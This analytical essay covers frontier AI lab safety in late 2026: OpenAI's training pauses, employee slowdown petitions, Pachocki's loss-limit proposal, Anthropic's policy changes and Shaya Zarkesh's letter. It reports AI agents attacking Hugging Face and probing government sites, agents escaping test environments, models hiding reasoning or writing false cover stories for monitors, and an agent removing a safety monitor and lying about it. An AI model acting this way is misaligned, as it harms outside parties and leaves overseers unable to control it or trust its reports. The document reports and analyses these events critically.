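News outlets gave different reasons for the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India traced it to the model that reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which fits the second explanation.

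Both pauses in training came after something had already gone wrong, as one would expect from a company that learns by trial and error. They show that OpenAI will accept delays, but they do not answer Robinson's objection to finding problems that way. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company found the fault in testing, before customers received the model. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI #188* that OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation, and released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

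The pauses were also short compared with those in the industries Robinson admired. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. After one reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the undamaged one beside it stayed shut until 1985. Those accidents were much worse than anything OpenAI's agents have done, so similar delays might have been excessive. But regulators decided when it was safe to restart the planes and the reactor, whereas OpenAI decided for itself. Industry leaders were by then discussing a joint slowdown, but no agreement required OpenAI to wait.

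### Training resumes, and GPT-6.2

By the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had already restarted its training, as it announced on 23 October. It had barred the models from the internet and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It had also assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped companies outside AI. The exercise was closer to what Robinson wanted, because OpenAI was deliberately looking for failures before they could hurt anyone.

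OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This wording leaves open whether a more determined agent could find a harder route.

The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research gave outsiders some reason for doubt. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents,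 of which the Hugging Face attack was the best-known case. In November it also let outside testers work within the company. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called them "somewhat embedded evaluators".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Citing the card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time, High in AI self-improvement. In the 2025 framework, High in self-improvement means roughly that the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI also found that the model was more aware of being tested and, in some tests, harder to monitor.

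Robinson had warned about models that recognise tests, and the finding makes this release harder to judge. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. If its successor did better in similar tests, it may have learned to stay within its instructions, or it may have become better at noticing when OpenAI was testing it.

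## Current employees' calls to slow down, July to November 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nearly everyone who publicly warned about a frontier lab had left it or was leaving. Neel Nanda was the only current employee who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter by name. On Tuesday 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand people working at AI companies, including Nanda, published a signed statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of its list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

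The signers included company leaders such as Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in protest, also signed. Leike and Pachocki could sign the same text because it did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need more time, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and institutions that would let the world control how fast AI research is automated.

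The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, obscured this distinction by reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A lab that slows down falls behind if its competitors only pretend to do the same, so much of the work of preparing for a slowdown would go into finding ways for labs and governments to check on one another.

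Signatories left widely varying comments beside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response after a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A signature is therefore evidence that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought a disaster was, or of whether they considered their own employer ready for AGI.

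Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories had understated the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of test environments today or machines replacing humanity later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different fears sign.

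The statement contains one plain claim about readiness, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress. Miles Brundage had said in 2024 that the world was not ready for AGI, and the heads of research at several labs had now conceded part of his point. That part was easy for them to concede because it made governments responsible for the missing tools.

### The signatures and the companies' support

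By 30 July there were more than 1,290 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Willison gave the number as 1,324 on 2 August. Outsiders can check named signatories against their public profiles, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers knew who some of the pseudonymous signatories were. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had decided to list him as roon.

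On the first evening, Andrew Trask roughly estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the list for company names and divided the results by the number of employees on LinkedIn. This gave 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The staff totals probably include many people who do not work on AI models, so the share among researchers was presumably higher. Many employees may not have heard of the statement yet, so those who did not sign had not necessarily rejected it.

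Signing was much less risky than speaking out had been in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, whereas most of these signatories were agreeing with their employers. thezvi reproduced statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said the petition was consistent with its own research on recursive self-improvement. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The number of signatories is good evidence that the concern is common inside the labs, but not that the signatories would give anything up for it.

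Meta's employees had less support. The company declined to comment, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called rival labs' talk about AI "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The same article reports three objections to the statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Other critics suspected the large labs of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to executives, but most of the signatories had no power to stop anything. OpenAI did pause some training on its own the following month, but only for two weeks, and a lab that stopped for a year would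 lose far more to its rivals.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned AI companies and their former employees as it considered several bills to regulate AI. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own'* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena from the city.

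Jacob Coxon testified that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. His September thread had not included a probability. His estimate was for losing control, not for extinction, so it is not directly comparable with Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for AI killing everyone within a decade. Coxon thought that a different path could still change the outcome.

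Alex Turner, who testified remotely, was a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, whereas most earlier warnings had come from OpenAI. When Menin asked how to balance safety against the technology race with China, Turner replied that China was not the only potential adversary, because there was a "reasonably high chance" that American labs were building one in the form of misaligned AI. Kokotajlo, who also testified remotely, asked the companies to be more open and to slow the development of their leading models.

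The companies' four witnesses testified under oath, but three worked in policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none did. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, and did not think it mattered, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the reply "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

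Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model without "an extremely strong case that we can keep" it under human control. She did not explain how OpenAI would decide whether its case was strong enough. OpenAI director Paul Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a loss of control within a year. His estimate covers the whole industry, not only OpenAI, but it is well above the 1% that Dwyer called unacceptable.

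Council members asked Dwyer, who was under oath, about the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that she said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information, but that it had strong policies against retaliation. The person who made the decision could have told the council much more. One of the bills would let whistleblowers collect part of the fines from companies that break the law, and another would give the city a "kill switch" for AI.

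### What unnamed staff told Axios

The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories had mostly worried about the future. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models they already had internally. The report cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Axios's headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which is a stronger claim than the article makes. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

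The sources said the companies had found some unreleased models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers normally read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of rule-breaking. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

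Axios published no test records to support these claims, such as transcripts that would show whether a model had written a false explanation. Its sources were anonymous and some worked outside the two companies, so readers cannot tell who had seen a test and who had heard about it from a colleague. Two dozen well-placed sources can establish that there is a dispute, but not how many people are on each side. Trask's figures suggest that the two companies had about 16,000 people between them, and a staff survey would show how many employees doubted that the models were safe to release.

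The public record supports part of their account. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes harder to monitor. In October the company had disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI had released both models, and nobody has published comparable evidence about the stronger, unreleased ones. Axios cited mathematical results as a sign of those models' power, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude, but such results don't show whether anyone can control the models.

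IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* and Daily Sabah repeated the Axios report, but neither had its own sources inside the labs. IBTimes UK also quoted Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Hearing from them directly would help because lawmakers could ask what they had seen themselves.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety rules the company had recently introduced might delay future models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had made clear that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither denied that staff were having the debate. The Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good answer to those who wanted the labs not to release their best models, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when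 they attacked Hugging Face, and a decision not to release them would not have prevented the attack.

### Amodei's essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down how fast it improved its models. One reason was that he thought progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said only that this could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it had not happened by September 2027, when that period ends.

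Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Leike and Sutskever disagreed at the time, because they planned to study many alignment problems on existing models. Amodei now believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The limits would need government support, partly because of competition law. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he did not name a rate of progress that would be too fast.

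Anthropic told investors much the same, writing in the registration document for its share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers write such sentences to protect a company from lawsuits, so this one may not reveal much about what Amodei intends. But it does mean shareholders and staff should not read his essay as a promise about when the next model will come out.

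In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A shared limit could protect Anthropic's lead, whatever the company's motives. In November, Amodei partly agreed, writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

### Evaluators inside the labs

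An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an outside organisation such as METR, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors among a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. They could work "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote in a passage from The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

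Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This was the most useful commitment either company made that autumn, because permanent evaluators could check the companies' other claims. An evaluator with an employee's access could find out whether managers had overruled a safety team or whether a training run had really stopped.

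Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by late November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI had also let some in. But on 3 December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect. Mowshowitz does not work at either lab, and the evaluators would be better witnesses. His explanation is plausible, though, since Brundage had described the same conflict between offering proof and protecting secrets when he left OpenAI. If the companies published the terms of access, outsiders could see what the evaluators may look at and what they may report without permission.

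### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first stage, so delaying it slows everything that follows. The delay was also a stronger form of restraint than holding back a finished product, because Anthropic put off creating the capabilities.

The spokesperson's remark is the only public evidence of the delay. Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, and "security" could mean preventing theft of the model or preventing the model from harming outsiders. OpenAI's pauses are easier to assess because the company gave their dates and described what had gone wrong beforehand. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could presumably confirm the delay if they have access to the company's training schedules. The delay did not commit Anthropic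 to any future delays.

### Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November, two days before the Axios report, Pachocki suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies measure the pace of progress by comparing how well their models predict text after pretraining. He wanted them to agree on a level of performance that none of them would exceed until safety research had caught up.

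A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To test it, researchers use text that was not in its training data. They take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms, and reverse the sign. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the pretraining loss is

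L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Pachocki calls this number log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

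These small improvements in prediction came with very large gains in ability, and Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expected more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but did not know what they would be. His reason for setting a limit on the loss is that a company cannot test for an ability nobody has thought of, but it can measure the loss during training and stop at the limit.

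Companies would stay above the agreed loss until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, gave the example of a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, the safeguard that Axios's sources said was failing. He thought AI might cause a sudden series of breakthroughs in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment research was unlikely to advance fast enough to make it safe to use them all.

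A limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models dangerous. Pachocki acknowledged that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could have made nearly all the progress of the next three years without breaking the agreement. Pachocki therefore proposed combining loss with other measurements, but he did not specify them.

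Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each company uses its own test data and its own way of splitting text into tokens, and a model that predicts longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and splitting the text as OpenAI does. It published a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might in future have to measure predictions per byte of text, which does not depend on how the text is split.

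The post did not commit OpenAI to stop at any point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would do the same. But OpenAI measured its own models on its private code, so outsiders have to take most of the scores on trust until evaluators repeat the test.

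### Early December 2026

In his second essay, published in late November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

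This assurance is weaker than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, under which a halt depended on whether Anthropic could control the risks of its own models. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he thought AI could be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. These are practical questions for Anthropic, because Hubinger admitted in September that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

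At the start of December, the labs had not agreed on a common limit, and the evaluators' access was still in dispute. Anthropic had not published its pretraining scores. Mowshowitz thought securities law might be part of the reason, since the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December.

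## Shaya Zarkesh's letter and the argument for building AGI before alignment is solved

Through the autumn of 2026 the labs kept training stronger models, while some of their senior researchers said nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence. Critics often call this a contradiction. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves published statements that they are building stronger models and that this problem is unsolved.

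### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might fail completely. The next month OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, which called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It added that learning to do so would take more technical work. An automated researcher need not be superintelligent, but it could help to build a system that is. OpenAI had therefore set a target date for the researcher without having a method for controlling a superintelligence it might help to build.

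Anthropic's chief executive expects similar dates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. These laws describe how models improve as companies train them with more computing power. That would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

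Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share sale that every new Claude speeds up work on its successor, and that in September Claude produced more than 90% of the changes to the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. METR examined the company for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, Sina Tech's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026) reports. METR attributed much of the speedup to AI's part in the research.

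Anthropic's alignment researchers are much less confident about alignment. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger published an essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but he worried about later ones, because so far people could check most of what models did, and developers had not yet had to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Ten months later he said there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence.

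Hubinger was giving his own opinion, but Anthropic lists human extinction among the risks of AI in an official document, its share prospectus. Companies include even unlikely risks in a prospectus, because investors may sue over a risk that was left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

### Why the two statements are compatible

A company can forecast that AI will soon do its research and admit that alignment is unsolved without contradicting itself, because the forecast is about capabilities and the admission is about its methods of control. A carmaker could likewise expect to finish a faster engine next year and admit that it has no brakes to match. The forecast makes the admission more alarming.

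There is a conflict only if one adds a rule that nobody should build what they cannot control, and both companies accept something close to this rule. OpenAI's version covers deploying a superintelligence, so it allows training one first, although the attack on Hugging Face showed that models can do damage during a test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe. Neither company has a method of control yet. To keep building without breaking their own rules, they have to believe that one will be found in time, or that stopping while others continue would leave the world in more danger. Supporters of the labs defend these beliefs with four arguments.

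### A less careful rival would lead

Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds the strongest systems. If a careful company withdrew, less careful companies or, as Amodei warned in September, authoritarian powers would still build AGI.

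The argument assumes that a careful company does not make its rivals much more reckless by competing with them. Suppose that a rival would build AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist, and that Anthropic would build it with a 10% risk. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 15%. But the rival may rush because it now has a competitor. If that raises its risk to 30%, the overall risk is back at 20%, and Anthropic has not reduced it. If the rival's risk rises further, the world would have been safer without Anthropic, even though Anthropic is still the more careful company. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

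Shaya Zarkesh came to believe that Anthropic's effect on the world might well be negative. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for computer use (training models to operate a computer as a person would), and later led a team that looked after internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had left about three months earlier, partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He dated the letter 26 November, updated it on 1 December and publicised it on X on 2 December, according to Sina Tech.

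Zarkesh's tone was much gentler than Jacob Coxon's. He thought that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic people, and that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world". But he argued that this altruism was part of the problem, because people who believe their company will do more good than its competitors have a moral as well as a commercial reason to keep it ahead. They then find it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would make it lose the lead. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

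According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, later wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined more than three years after the company's founding, so he must have learned of the early doubts from colleagues or documents. He was much better placed to observe the later change, which happened while he worked there.

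Zarkesh thought Anthropic had done harm by speeding up the race and by helping China. It had sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. It had helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. He was more worried about Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of China and of its competitors, which he thought had hampered cooperation.

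He also thought the two kinds of harm were connected. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying it does not trust anyone else to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. If its staff decided that OpenAI was fairly responsible, they would lose much of their reason for racing it. Coxon had noticed "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about its rivals, and Zarkesh's argument explains why it might persist among intelligent and well-meaning people. Zarkesh admitted that he had not seen how much motivated reasoning he was doing until he left.

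He called OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses in November "a true olive branch", because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would publish theirs. But he accepted that OpenAI might favour a limit based on loss because it would suit its competitive position, and that loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

Amodei's next essay, published on 30 November, mentioned OpenAI's disclosure in one approving sentence and did not say whether Anthropic would publish its own figures, according to Sina Tech. Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day, and Zarkesh complained that they likewise ignored Anthropic's proposals and recent concessions. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have far more influence if they proposed rules together. These omissions fit his account of mutual distrust, but they could have other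 explanations. Anthropic was still in the quiet period after its share sale, and Zarkesh acknowledged that Amodei might have reasonable objections to measuring progress by loss.

The incentive he described is real, but it does not show that Anthropic's distrust is mistaken. Zarkesh said he had once attributed some of Altman's decisions to bad motives, but concluded this was too pessimistic after hearing the other side. However, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner questioned Altman's honesty while on OpenAI's board, and they had no need to justify Anthropic's speed. Zarkesh also spent his three months away talking to people including employees of other labs, and may have replaced some of Anthropic's biases with theirs.

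His verdict on Anthropic's overall effect is harder to test than his account of its reasoning, because it depends on what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic. Nobody can observe that, and he offered no estimate. He did not ask his former colleagues to close the company. He thought it was now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, if it questioned some of the beliefs that had got it there. He also urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

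### The credit he gave Anthropic

Zarkesh praised the company for publishing alignment research, working with politicians and helping make the public aware of AI's risks. He gave it a "great deal of credit" for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving capabilities researchers to safety work.

Amodei's essay of 30 November gave details that Anthropic's spokesperson had left out a week earlier. Anthropic had postponed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and might extend the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others would follow, including some leaders of capabilities work. He presented these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them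 permanent.

The delay counts against the simplest reading of Zarkesh's letter, that Anthropic would never accept falling behind, but he wrote only that the bar for such decisions was high. He also left around the beginning of September, before Anthropic announced any of these measures, so his experience there is little evidence of how it decided on them.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

One of Zarkesh's examples of safety giving way to competition was Anthropic's reversal of its decision to end zero data retention. Under this arrangement, Anthropic does not keep what a customer sends to Claude, which makes misuse harder to find afterwards.

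His other example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, bears more directly on AGI. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if the company could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic said it would unilaterally delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was the argument about less careful rivals, and it added that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the US government had become less willing to regulate. It thought no company could easily meet the strictest requirements unless the others cooperated. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it requires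 regular reports on risk.

This candour has some value. If Anthropic would have broken its promise under pressure, outsiders were better off learning this in February than during a crisis. But the old rule had one great advantage: it depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards. The new one makes a pause depend on how Anthropic judges its rivals, and Zarkesh argues that the company has an incentive to judge them harshly.

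A pause that requires a lead may also never happen. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 infers this from Anthropic's behaviour, as the company has published no such plan. If the inference is right, CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would be very little time to solve a problem that Hubinger called hard after years of working on it.

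Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode AI also included the policy change in a list of reasons to doubt the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz compared this list with Amodei's answer, a list of sacrifices that count in the company's favor. Amodei cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 and export controls, its delay of Claude Mythos, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its strict blocking of biology questions, none of which replaces a rule about when to stop. Mowshowitz agreed that these were substantial sacrifices, but thought that outside circumstances had forced several of them.

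### Safety research needs frontier models

In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is that it needs to study the most advanced systems. It expected some of the worst problems to appear only as models approached human ability, and some safety techniques to work only on large models. Later events have supported part of this, because researchers could not study how a model recognises a test or hides its reasoning from a monitor until they had models that could do these things.

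Safety researchers need access to a frontier model, but their employer does not have to be the one advancing the frontier. METR examined Anthropic's models without building any of its own, and the embedded evaluators can do the same. Anthropic could reply that a company decides what outsiders may see, and that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get one of its models before release. That is a reason for a law guaranteeing access, and it would apply equally if Anthropic were in third place.

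The labs could also study their existing models for longer before they train the next ones. Amodei now wants to do this because he thinks current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. If he is right, the need for frontier models is no longer a reason to move fast, though it helped justify Anthropic's work in its early years. Faster progress also creates some of the dangers that researchers then study. Swarms of agents that break into other companies, for example, would not have existed with the models of 2023, though researchers could also have learned little about such swarms from those models.

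### AI will help to solve alignment

OpenAI built its Superalignment project on the hope that an AI system could do alignment research, and the idea is more plausible now than in 2023. Alignment experts are scarce, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model day and night. If Claude can speed up the development of its successor, it can presumably speed up some safety research too, so a problem that would take people twenty years might take two.

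For this to work, there has to be a period when a system is capable enough to do the research but not yet dangerous enough to corrupt it, and people have to be able to check the results. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 show that checking is much easier in some fields than in others. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and later cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People can accept such a proof without trusting Claude's intentions. Researchers have no equivalent way to check whether a model will reliably do what people intend, because they cannot yet state that goal precisely enough for a computer to verify. A subtly misaligned system could offer a convincing but faulty method, and the people reading it might approve it.

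Amodei shares some of this concern. In a post on X on 25 November, he warned against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research because the systems may not be trustworthy, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

The same models also speed up capabilities research, so alignment could fall further behind even with AI's help. Amodei has proposed legislation that would give safety researchers a head start with each new generation. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to develop the next frontier models, Diario TI reports. Anthropic is already trying a similar waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, according to Sina Tech.

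### A leader can shape the rules

Anthropic's founders also hoped to improve the whole industry by example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The same can happen with customers. It also happened in September, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and Altman quickly matched the promise.

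Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension here". A leading company can do more to pull the others upwards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This makes it hard to defend the claim that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark on Calvin's list that Anthropic apparently made after the White House agreement. Second place might be the better position if it offers less influence but also less acceleration.

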